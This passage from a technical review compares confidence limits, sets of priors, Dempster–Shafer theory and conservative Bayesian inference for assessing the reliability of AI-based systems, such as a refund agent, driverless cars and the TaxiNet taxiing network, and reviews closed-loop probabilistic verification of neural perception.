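| Module tests | 0.992 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 18 of 20 complete cases | 0.520 | 0 | 0.480 |
| 12 of 20 complete cases | 0 | 0.877 | 0.123 |

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from one by every mass from the other. Each product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts towards the conflict K. The rule then discards K and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again:

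m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) m₂(C)]/(1 − K),

where the sum runs over all pairs of sets B and C whose overlap is A.

With 18 successes, there is no conflict, and the belief that the agent is adequate rises to 0.996. With 12, the conflict K is 0.992 × 0.877 = 0.87. After division by 1 − K, the belief in "adequate" is still 0.94, because the module evidence was slightly stronger. A team that looked only at this figure would release the agent, even though the two sources largely contradict each other.

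Dempster's rule has to be applied to the agent's reliability, not to the outcome of its next case. Suppose the shop asked whether the next refund will be correct and assigned masses of about 0.89 to success from the module tests and 0.82 from the 18 successes. The rule would combine them into about 0.98, higher than either, because it treats them as independent evidence about one event. But two tests that each suggest a success rate of about 90% don't support a rate of 98%.

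### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, criticised the division by 1 − K in 1979 with an example of two doctors and one patient. The first doctor is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The second is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Both consider only the tumour possible, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other products are conflict, so K = 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − K gives the tumour a belief of 1, meaning certainty, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

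Other researchers responded with rules that treat the conflict differently.

| Rule | Result for Zadeh's patient |
|---|---|
| Dempster | Tumour 1 |
| Yager (1987): conflict becomes uncommitted mass | Tumour 0.0001, uncommitted 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade (1988): each conflicting product goes to "one or the other" | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |
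| Murphy (2000): average the sources, then combine the average with itself | Meningitis and concussion 0.4999 each, tumour 0.0002 |

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. Each doctor assigned zero mass to the other's diagnosis, which rules it out entirely. Multiplying ordinary probabilities with the same zeros would also leave only the tumour. If we allow a 5% chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, and move that share to uncommitted mass, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 48% each and the tumour only 1%. This defence is convincing for the doctors, but it requires someone to judge each source's reliability before combining them, just as the shop must decide how much weight to give its module tests.

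For the refund agent with 12 successes, Yager's rule gives "adequate" a belief of 0.12 and a plausibility of 0.99. This wide range fairly describes the contradictory evidence, but the shop can conclude almost nothing from it.

Conflict also matters when developers use the theory to combine sensor data inside an AI system. In 2021 Han, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks to produce belief masses from different views of the same object, and combined them with Dempster's rule. Suppose two views each assign 0.9 to a different class and leave 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule reduces the uncommitted mass to about 0.05, although the views contradict each other. In 2024 Xu, Si and colleagues proposed averaging the evidence instead, which would leave the uncommitted mass at 0.1. They tested the method on six data sets, including items whose views disagreed. These experiments only involved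 classifying single objects, so they do not show how well the theory combines module tests with system tests.

Researchers have also built Dempster–Shafer versions of Bayesian networks to calculate system reliability. According to Walter and colleagues, these models usually do not include test data. Adding it is possible but complicates an already demanding calculation.

### Comparing the three approaches

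| | Confidence limits | Sets of priors | Dempster–Shafer theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | Test counts and the system's structure | The same, plus ranges for prior means and strengths | Belief masses for each source |
| Sign of conflict | None | A wider interval | A large K, or more uncommitted mass under Yager's rule |
| Result after 18 of 20 | 95% limit of 0.86 | Mean between 0.86 and 0.92 | Belief of 0.996 that R is at least 0.8 |
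| Result after 12 of 20 | 95% limit of 0.80 | Mean between 0.68 and 0.87 | Belief of 0.94 (Dempster), or 0.12 (Yager) |

All three methods usually assume independent sources, but they respond differently when the sources are dependent. Confidence limits for redundant modules can be far too high. In Dempster–Shafer theory, overlapping evidence inflates belief. If the shop combines two reports of the same 18 successes, its belief in "adequate" from the complete cases rises from 0.52 to 0.77. In 2008, Denœux proposed a cautious rule under which repeating a piece of evidence changes nothing. Sets of priors do not correct for double counting, but an assessor who suspects it can lower the minimum strength of the prior.

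A confidence limit is the easiest result to use, because the shop only has to compare it with 0.80. But after 12 successes the pooled limit is 0.798, so a single refund could determine whether it reaches 0.80. The limit also doesn't give the probability that the agent is adequate, which the shop would need in order to weigh the cost of wrong refunds against the cost of a delay.

The set of priors does give a range of such probabilities. After 18 successes, the probability that the agent is adequate is at least 91% under every prior in the set, so the shop can release it without agreeing on one. After 12 successes, the probability ranges from about 7% to more than 97%. *Robust Bayesian Reliability* notes that ordinary rules for weighing costs have to be adapted to ranges like these. A cautious shop would act on the lowest value and not release the agent.

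More tests may not resolve the disagreement quickly. If the shop ran 20 more cases and 18 succeeded, the total would be 30 of 40, and the mean would lie between 0.77 and 0.87, a range that still includes values above and below the requirement. By then, finding out why the first batch went so badly would be more useful than running more tests.

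## How much can be claimed when the whole system has been tested little and has not failed?

Suppose the maker of the car with camera and lidar channels wants to claim that the pair misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000. The pair has faced a few thousand pedestrians on a test track and missed none. The maker needs about 30,000 pedestrians with no misses for 95% confidence under the zero-failure formula. That formula does not use anything else the maker knows, such as how well each channel did in its own tests. A full prior could include this knowledge, but when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

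In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then calculates the posterior under the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. Unlike the sets of beta priors in the previous section, it allows priors of any shape and gives only the worst result.

### Finding the least favourable prior

Let X be the pair's unknown failure probability. The maker designed the pair to reach ε = 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim p = 1 in 10,000. The assessor believes with probability θ that X is at most ε, and has no other opinion about X. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove which prior gives the lowest confidence in the claim. When no test has failed, the reasoning is short:

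1. A system with failure probability x passes n tests with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises.
2. A good system adds least to the claim if it is the kind least likely to pass. The prior therefore puts all of θ at ε, the highest value that the belief allows.
3. A bad system does most damage to the claim if it is the kind most likely to pass. The prior therefore puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p.
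4. Bayes' theorem then has only two possibilities to compare:

P(X ≤ p | n tests without failure) = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ/[θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Every other prior that fits the belief gives at least this much confidence. To reach confidence c, the maker needs

n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)]/ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)].

| Prior confidence θ that the pair meets its goal | Demands without failure for 95% confidence in the claim |
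|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57,100 |
| 0.5 | 32,700 |
| 0.8 | 17,300 |
| 0.9 | 8,300 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

With θ = 0.9, the maker needs just over a quarter of the classical 30,000 demands. With θ = 0.5, it needs slightly more than the classical number, and the two methods require the same number at about θ = 0.56. An assessor who starts at θ = 0.95 needs no tests, because they already believe the claim as strongly as required.

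No amount of testing can show that the failure probability is below ε, because the assessor's belief allows it to be exactly ε. Claims only slightly weaker than ε require many tests. With θ = 0.9, showing that the pair fails on at most 1.2 demands in 100,000 would take about 370,000 demands, compared with 250,000 by the classical formula.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. For the expected failure probability, a bad system raises it most when X is roughly 1/n, because such a system fails often but still has a fair chance of passing n tests. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 demands without a failure, the prior in the steps above gives an expected failure probability of 1.8 in 100,000, but the worst case is 4.9 in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that using a worst-case prior derived for another question always makes the result too optimistic.

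### Where the starting confidence comes from

Component tests, verification and design evidence all enter the calculation through θ. Suppose each channel detects 1,500 out of 1,500 pedestrians in its own test. With uniform priors, the assessor can be about 98% sure that both channels miss fewer than 3.16 pedestrians in 1,000. If they fail independently, the pair then misses fewer than one in 100,000. But the assessor is only 80% sure of independence, and assumes nothing about the pair's miss rate if the failures are dependent. So θ is at least 0.8 × 0.98, or about 0.79, and the pair must handle about 18,200 joint demands without a failure.

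Further tests of the separate channels would hardly help. Even if the assessor knew that each channel was good enough, θ would be 0.8 and the pair would still need 17,300 joint demands. Raising the confidence in independence from 80% to 95% would reduce that number to about 3,300. In a system like this, evidence about shared causes of failure helps the maker more than further component tests do.

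For software that engineers have verified against strict requirements, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The assessor then lowers this figure to allow for doubts about the data, and can raise it again if the system operates without failure in simulation. Few makers of learned systems have such historical data. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar systems meet their goal, an assessor would need 29 earlier systems, all of which met theirs.

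If the assessor set θ at 0.9 partly because of the 8,300 failure-free demands on the track, those demands can't also be counted as the n demands in the formula.

### Claims about self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND calculation for fatal crashes. The claim is that a car is as safe as human drivers, with at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim, compared with 275 million under the classical formula. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

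One proposed basis for 90% confidence is a simple safety subsystem that backs up the car's learned software, for example by bringing the car to a stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. Even so, 90% confidence is hard to justify, because it must apply to the whole car and to a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The method is more practical for a farm or factory vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles. With 90% confidence that the vehicle meets that goal, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 miles.

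Earlier versions of the method covered only systems that had never failed in testing, such as nuclear protection software. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues extended it to records with a few failures. The extension requires a lower limit on the failure rate, which they set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles because a tyre or engine could fail even if the software were perfect. After a death, the least favourable prior places good cars at this lower limit instead of at ε. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so under this prior it is strong evidence that the car is bad.

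| Deaths | Claimed limit, per billion miles | Miles needed, uniform prior | Miles needed, conservative method with θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 8.72 | 6.4 billion | 78.9 billion |

The death rate in the second row, 43 in 78.9 billion miles, is one-sixteenth of the limit it supports. If the car that had driven 69 million miles without a death then caused one, it would need about 1.5 billion more miles to restore 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers.

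Much of this severity comes from the lower limit. At that limit of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, all the driving in the United States would cause less than one death every 300 years, so accident statistics would probably justify a higher limit. Raising it to one in 10¹² would reduce the 1.5 billion extra miles to about 850 million. With a lower limit of zero, a single death would reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero permanently.

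### Perfect software and suspicious tests

Some software is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. The assessor can then set ε to zero and let θ be the probability of perfection, and the formula becomes

θ/[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, about 7,500 demands without a failure support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and enough of them will support a claim of any failure rate above zero. The shop's rule that blocks refunds larger than the original payment is a candidate for such a claim, but a learned pedestrian detector is not, because its makers expect it to make some errors.

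All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor express doubt about this assumption. In their model, the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous test failed. In the extreme case, a system passes either every test or none. A system that fails on just over one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a test series of any length. Such a record without failures could occur if the track presented only easy pedestrians, or if the scoring program overlooked some of the misses.

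Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a system meets its goal of at most 1 failure per 100,000 demands, and sees a 1% chance that the test results are correlated. Under this model, guaranteed confidence in the weaker claim of at most 1 failure per 10,000 demands rises to about 97.5% after 55,000 demands without a failure. It then falls to 79% after 300,000 and 34% after 500,000. Even a system that met its goal exactly would probably have failed by then, so a flaw in the tests becomes the better explanation for the absence of failures.

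If the software may be perfect, confidence levels off instead of declining, because perfection also explains a clean record of any length. The limit is θ/(θ + (1 − p)d), where d is the prior probability that the tests are positively correlated. With θ = 0.7 and d = 5%, confidence never exceeds 93%. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to reduce d to about 3.7% by other means, for example by injecting errors to check that the scoring program catches them.

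Salako and Zhao also found that a long test record with a few isolated failures can support more confidence than a perfect one, because the isolated failures show that the tests do not all pass or fail together. However, each additional failure greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it further.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

A maker who retrains the camera detector would like to count the old version's record as evidence for the new one. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. For a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, with θ = 0.9, they calculated how many more miles the new version must drive to give 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The same calculation applies to a car that moves to a new city.

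| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Extra miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With φ = 80%, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million the old one needed from scratch, because the assessor's 90% confidence concerned only the old version. The least favourable prior gives a 20% probability to the case where the old version was nearly perfect and the new one does not meet the claim. The old version's record cannot rule out that case, and a very long record raises its probability relative to the other possibilities. An assessor who can also defend a direct belief about the new version, for example from its own component tests, should add it to the analysis.

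The argument for an update is therefore important. A better module can make the whole system worse, so running both versions of the system on the same recorded cases would support φ = 99% more strongly than the new detector's own test score would.

### Releasing a system in stages

A maker can put a few cars on the road and add more as the record grows, instead of seeking all the evidence before release. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed a conservative version of this in 2022, called confidence bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the method as calculating a lower limit on the probability of operating without failure over a limited future period. The maker keeps exposure small while the evidence is weak, and the predictions improve as the cars continue to operate safely.

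More can be claimed about a short future period than a long one. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that a safety function is perfect, and it then handles n demands without failing. Under the least favourable prior, the chance that it handles the next n without failing is at least 97.4%. Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone with no particular opinion beforehand would give only about even odds of this. For the next n/10 demands, the assessor's chance is at least 99.6%, so the maker could expand in small steps, each with a limited risk. The people on the road still bear that risk, and a changed version or a new city weakens the evidence for the next step.

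### When the records omit the type of failure

Operational records often show that something failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that either accepts a car's planned path or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). The two can be hard to tell apart because, after the car brakes, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

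In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor errs on at most 1.09 decisions in 10 billion. The missing detail doesn't affect the number of clean decisions required if there are no failures, but it makes a very large difference after a single failure. They assumed a first run of about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions and calculated how many more would restore 95% confidence.

| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions needed |
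|---|---|
| One failure of unknown type | about 10¹⁰ |
| Its type, and that neither type can be rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 10¹³ |
| Its type, but only a lower limit on the total failure rate | No number is enough |

The last row follows from the least favourable prior. If the failure was a false positive, this prior can be one in which every good monitor makes only false negatives. A good monitor could not then have produced the failure, so the monitor must be bad. If the record gives only the number of failures, even a conservative analysis can miss this possibility and be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the analysis for every combination of failure types that fits the record and using the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each.

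The numbers are illustrative, and the study does not convert the monitor's errors into crashes per mile. The gap between 10¹³ and infinity comes entirely from a lower limit that the assessor must justify. Failure types should be recorded from the start, because it may be impossible to recover them later.

### Estimating a learned module's failure rate

An assessor who wants to justify θ for a system with a learned module needs an estimate of how often that module fails in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build one for image classifiers, partly to supply prior knowledge for conservative Bayesian inference. They combine the operational profile with local robustness, which is how consistently the classifier gives the right answer when an input changes slightly. The method has four steps:

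1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell must be smaller than the distance between the closest known inputs with different correct labels, so that all inputs in a cell should share one label.
2. Estimate the probability πᵢ that an input in real use falls in cell i, by smoothing the distribution of collected data.
3. Estimate the failure rate fᵢ in each cell by testing the classifier on many slightly altered inputs.
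4. Add up the results to get the overall failure probability, λ = Σ πᵢfᵢ, along with its uncertainty.

This is the formula for failure probability from the first section, with each tiny cell treated as a type of demand. Dong and colleagues tried it on three artificial datasets whose inputs are points in a square.

| Dataset | Error on ordinary test data | Average failure rate of cells | Estimate weighted by the operational profile |
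|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting raised the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because most errors occurred near the middle of the square, where inputs were most common. If the test data had come from the same operational profile, the test error should have been close to the weighted estimate. With sparse data, however, the test error was almost ten times higher. One possible reason is that the method gives each cell without labelled data the label that the classifier predicts most often there. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts its answers as correct.

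The calculated uncertainty doesn't cover this kind of error. In the main example, the upper confidence limit is 0.490%, barely above the estimate of 0.489%. Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, including that the data represent real use, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that the estimates for different cells are independent. They acknowledge that developers often collect balanced training data instead of representative data. With photographs, the number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so they compressed the images to a few features to estimate the operational profile and tested only a random sample of small regions.

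### From the module to a safety argument

Dong and colleagues connect the module's estimate to the whole system by starting from the accidents the system must avoid. Their main case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and other equipment in a tank. A team goes through the data passing between modules and asks what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. For example, if the detector misclassifies a pipe, the robot may come too close to it. The team arranges these chains of events in a fault tree, then works back from the tolerable accident rate to the highest acceptable failure rate for the classifier. They compare the estimate of λ with that limit to see whether the classifier meets it.

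The accident target in the case study could not be set from experience, because data were lacking on how often human divers and remote operators have accidents. The case study therefore demonstrates the procedure but doesn't establish that the robot is safe. The argument also covers only classification, and leaves the detector's location errors, timing and tracking for later work.

Another case study used a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training its classifier on deliberately altered images reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates suggested that this training could make the classifier less reliable overall. The same kind of training had lowered the estimated failure rate of the underwater robot's classifier.

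The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dong and colleagues adapted templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), which divide the argument into claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. The templates also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, such as test data that omit some conditions. For the classifier, one defeater would be that the labels for empty cells came from its own predictions. Assessors must answer each defeater or reduce their confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating this reduction is still a research topic, and that in many situations assessors will have to judge it qualitatively.

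### Does the prior hide a judgement?

A critic could object that θ is only an opinion, and that the formula makes it look like a measurement. The table for the pair of detectors supports this objection. Raising θ from 0.9 to 0.95 removes the need for 8,300 tests, yet few people could explain why their confidence is 0.95 rather than 0.9. The method is conservative only about what the assessor does not specify, so if θ is too high, the result will also be too high.

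Every Bayesian analysis contains such a judgement, and here it is explicit. Even a uniform prior is not neutral, because it gives the pair only a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting its goal of a failure probability no higher than 1 in 100,000. Few makers would test a system they had so little faith in. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interviews in which experts consider possible test results and say how surprising each would be. Others can then check the reasons for θ, although this does not make θ correct.

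Stating θ also shows how much a disagreement between assessors affects the testing required. If one assessor of the detectors chooses 0.8 and another 0.9, their requirements differ by about 9,000 demands, and 17,300 demands without a failure would satisfy both. A third assessor who chooses 0.5 would require 32,700, at which point the prior evidence no longer reduces the testing needed.

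## Can a model of the whole system replace tests of it?

Conservative Bayesian inference uses component-level evidence only to support an assessor's confidence in the whole system. Another approach calculates the system's behaviour from its modules. Engineers measure the errors of the perception module, which turns sensor data into an estimate of the surroundings, and combine these measurements with models of the controller and the physical environment. They can then calculate the chance that the system reaches an unsafe state. This uses module data much better than multiplying module reliabilities does. But it can't fully replace system tests, because the result is only as accurate as the model, and checking the model requires observations of the real system.

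### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. Its detector misses the obstacle in 10% of camera frames, and the car crashes if the detector misses it in three successive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in three given frames is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But successive frames look alike, so whatever caused one miss will often cause another. If a miss is followed by another with probability 0.6, the chance is

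0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%.

Both detectors have an average accuracy of 90%, because the one with clustered misses rarely misses a frame after a detection (4.4% of the time). A component test on shuffled images therefore cannot distinguish them. A detector with higher average accuracy can even be less safe. One that missed 20% of frames independently would make twice as many errors as the detector with clustered misses, but it would be safer here because it would miss three given frames only 0.8% of the time.

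For a longer approach, engineers can use a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. The states are no current miss, one miss, two misses in a row, and a crash. From "one miss", the chain moves to "two misses" with probability 0.6 and back to "no current miss" with probability 0.4. Over ten frames, the chance of a crash is 0.7% if misses are independent and 13.5% if they are clustered.

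### From test images to the chance of an accident

The same method works for a system that steers, where each error changes what the camera sees next:

1. Divide the possible situations into a limited number of states, such as ranges of distance and direction.
2. Run the perception module on labelled data from every state and count its outputs. A table of these counts, with a row for each true state and a column for each output, is called a confusion matrix.
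3. Divide each count by the total for its row. This gives the probability of each output in each state. The table of probabilities, called a probabilistic abstraction, replaces the camera and the perception module.
4. Write down which command the controller gives for each output, and how each command changes the state.
5. Join everything into one Markov chain and use a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a chosen state.

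*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The plane is unsafe if it is more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course. The team divided position into five ranges and heading into three, and tested the network on 11,108 images. The confusion matrix for heading was as follows.

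| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Suppose the plane is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The network gets its position right 84.2% of the time and its heading right 67.5% of the time. The model treats these errors as independent, so both estimates are right 57% of the time. In another 4.5% of cases, the network places the plane too far right but pointing left. These two errors cancel out, so the controller still steers straight. Altogether, the plane has a 61% chance of continuing straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left.

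After an unnecessary right turn, the plane has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which the model counts as turning too far. So the chance of an unsafe heading within two steps is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. Wrong left turns add almost nothing, because the network nearly always recognises a plane that is pointing left. The overall heading accuracy of 70% does not show this difference between right and left turns.

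Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82% of the images, and the network's accuracy for heading on those was 76%, compared with 70% without the check. If the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of rejections in a row. With the check, the calculated chance of an accident fell, and the calculated chance of stopping was very small. But the model treats each image as an independent draw. If low sun causes one rejection, it will probably cause the next few, so the real system might stop much more often than calculated.

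The model checker needed less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. Confidence intervals were much harder to compute. The team obtained them at levels from 95% to 99%, but only for four steps, and had to leave out any error that never occurred in the data. They did not compare the calculated probabilities with runs of a real or simulated plane.

### Three sources of error

A calculation like this can be wrong for several reasons, each with its own remedy.

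- **Too little module data.** TaxiNet never placed a plane at the far left of the taxiway to the right of the centre line. That error would be dangerous, because the controller would usually respond by turning further left. But the test had only 398 images from the far left, so by the zero-failure formula the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. The Markov chain sets it to zero. More images would reduce this uncertainty.
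- **A wrong abstraction.** The states may leave out something that affects the errors, such as whether the detector missed the previous frame. The model of the controller or the vehicle may also be wrong. More images of the same kind only make the wrong answer more precise.
- **A changed environment.** The probabilities may have been right for the airport where the team collected the images, but wrong for another airport or for winter. Engineers need new data from the new conditions.

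### A separate abstraction for each condition

An abstraction can wrongly leave out a factor such as lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated heading correctly on 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The team built a separate Markov chain for each condition and joined the chains into sequences in which each condition lasted 20 steps. For comparison, they built a pooled model that draws the lighting at random at each step, using the proportions of bright and dark images in the whole dataset.

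The table gives the calculated chance that the plane becomes unsafe within 40 steps. The plane has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight, and the calculation assumes the worst starting positions for the remaining cases.

| Lighting | Chance of becoming unsafe |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
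| Pooled model | 30.7% |

The pooled model overstates the risk in bright conditions tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark. It has the same error as the calculation with independent misses, because real darkness persists from one frame to the next.

Engineers often don't know the order of conditions in advance. If a set of starting positions limits the error probability to ε in every condition, and the plane is still within that set after each stretch that it completes safely, then the chance of an error in k stretches is at most

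1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ,

whatever the order. For bright conditions, Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives at most 9.6% for ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark, the smallest ε they could use was about 0.306. The limit is then 52% for two stretches and 97% for ten, which is too high to be useful.

These limits are certain for the Markov chains, but they carry no confidence level for the real plane, because the probabilities in the chains are point estimates. The paper does not compare its results with observed runs, and it warns that the high error probabilities should be treated with caution because the models are so simplified. The low figures need caution too. In the paper's other example, a simulated racing car, the calculated chance of an error was 33.8% on four left turns, 6.9% on four right turns and zero on four straights. The zero means only that no error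 seen in testing leads to a crash on a straight. The comparison between left and right turns is probably more useful, since it shows designers where the car needs work.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, deal with limited data by giving each probability a range. They studied a car that brakes when its detector sees a stationary obstacle. Their method builds the ranges as follows:

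1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, such as 45 to 50 metres.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. If the final result should hold with confidence 1 − α and there are m bins, each interval needs confidence 1 − α/m, so that the chance of any interval being wrong is at most α.
3. Widen each interval, because the detector works better at the near edge of a bin than at the far edge. The team fits a smooth curve to all the data and widens the interval by the amount that the curve changes within the bin.

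For 95% confidence across all 20 bins together, each bin's interval needs 99.75% confidence. If the detector sees the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 frames in a bin, that interval runs from about 87% to 93%. If the curve changes by four percentage points across the bin, the interval must be widened by that much on each side, to 83% to 97%. Narrower bins need less of this widening, but they have fewer frames each and therefore wider confidence intervals to begin with.

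Combining the ranges with models of the controller and the car produces an interval Markov decision process. The model checker then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of stopping safely that the ranges allow. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these two values with confidence of at least 1 − α. The proof requires that the models cover everything the controller and the car can do, and that the detection rate varies no more within a bin than the curve indicates.

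They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a version of the YOLO11 object detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure the detector, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 frames. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, so the 95% confidence interval for its chance of stopping safely was about 30% to 38%. The model's range contained this whole interval for every bin width they tried. An older method that used exact detection rates never produced a range containing the interval, and the model without the widening did so only with narrow bins.

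This is better evidence than either aircraft study, because the team compared the calculation with runs of the complete system. But a wide enough range will contain almost any result, and the team acknowledges that broad bins made the ranges quite conservative. The team also does not state which confidence level it used in this test.

The confidence intervals treat frames as independent, but all 181,000 frames came from 500 drives. With bins 5 metres wide, each drive contributes about nine frames to a bin. If those nine almost always succeed or fail together, the bin has about 500 independent results instead of 4,300, and its interval should be about three times as wide.

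In the model, detection also depends only on the car's current state, not on the previous frame. In the first braking example, a miss rate of 7% to 13% would give a 0.03% to 0.22% chance of three misses in a row, far below the true 3.6%. To cover the clustered misses, the range would have to include the 60% miss rate that follows a miss. Engineers could instead add the detector's previous output to the state and estimate separate miss rates after a detection and after a miss. They would need recordings with the frames in order and enough misses to estimate the miss rate after a miss.

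### Checking the model in a new environment

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a test of whether an interval model still applies after the environment changes. They use data from the original environment to estimate ranges for the perception error rates, and calculate the lowest probability of success that these ranges allow. They then run the system in the new environment, record its perception errors, and use Bayesian inference to calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. The result is a nested guarantee, such as 90% confidence that the system succeeds at least 70% of the time.

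Suppose the old range for a detector's miss rate was 7% to 13%. If the detector misses 40 of 100 frames in the new environment, a uniform prior gives almost no chance that the new rate lies within that range. If it misses 10 of 100, the middle of the range, the probability is only about 68%, because 100 frames are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A low probability can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that there is too little new data.

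The main experiment used an artificial task in which an agent had to reach a target whose position it could estimate only roughly. The team divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. At 95% confidence in the ranges, the guaranteed chance of success was 69% from the starting corner and 84% from a point near the target. They then ran the agent 1,000 times in each of several environments, some of which added a constant error to the estimates.

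| Environment | Observed success | Confidence that the model still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four sets of runs | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Added error of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| Added error of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| Added error of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The method perfectly separated the unchanged environment from all ten changed ones. However, Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller errors because they were not certain whether those environments were outside the model. Engineers would most need help with these borderline cases.

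The confidence figures in the table are also medians over the tiles, but the guarantee requires the error rates in every tile to lie within their ranges. Even if each of 576 tiles independently had a 99% chance of meeting this requirement, the chance that all of them did would be only 0.3%. The median is useful for noticing a change, but it can't serve as the confidence level of a safety claim.

The guaranteed success rate can also depend heavily on the size of the tiles. In a small trial, shrinking them from 0.8 to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed rate from 6.7% to 69.5% for the same agent. A low guarantee may therefore be due more to a coarse model than to a dangerous system.

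A second experiment used images of a toy car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The guaranteed chance of reaching the top was 99.9%, but this was for states in which the car was already near the top and moving at or close to full speed. Peper and colleagues say the method's most obvious limitation is the size of the models. A car in traffic has far more than two state variables, and the number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of variables.

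### Working backwards from the accident

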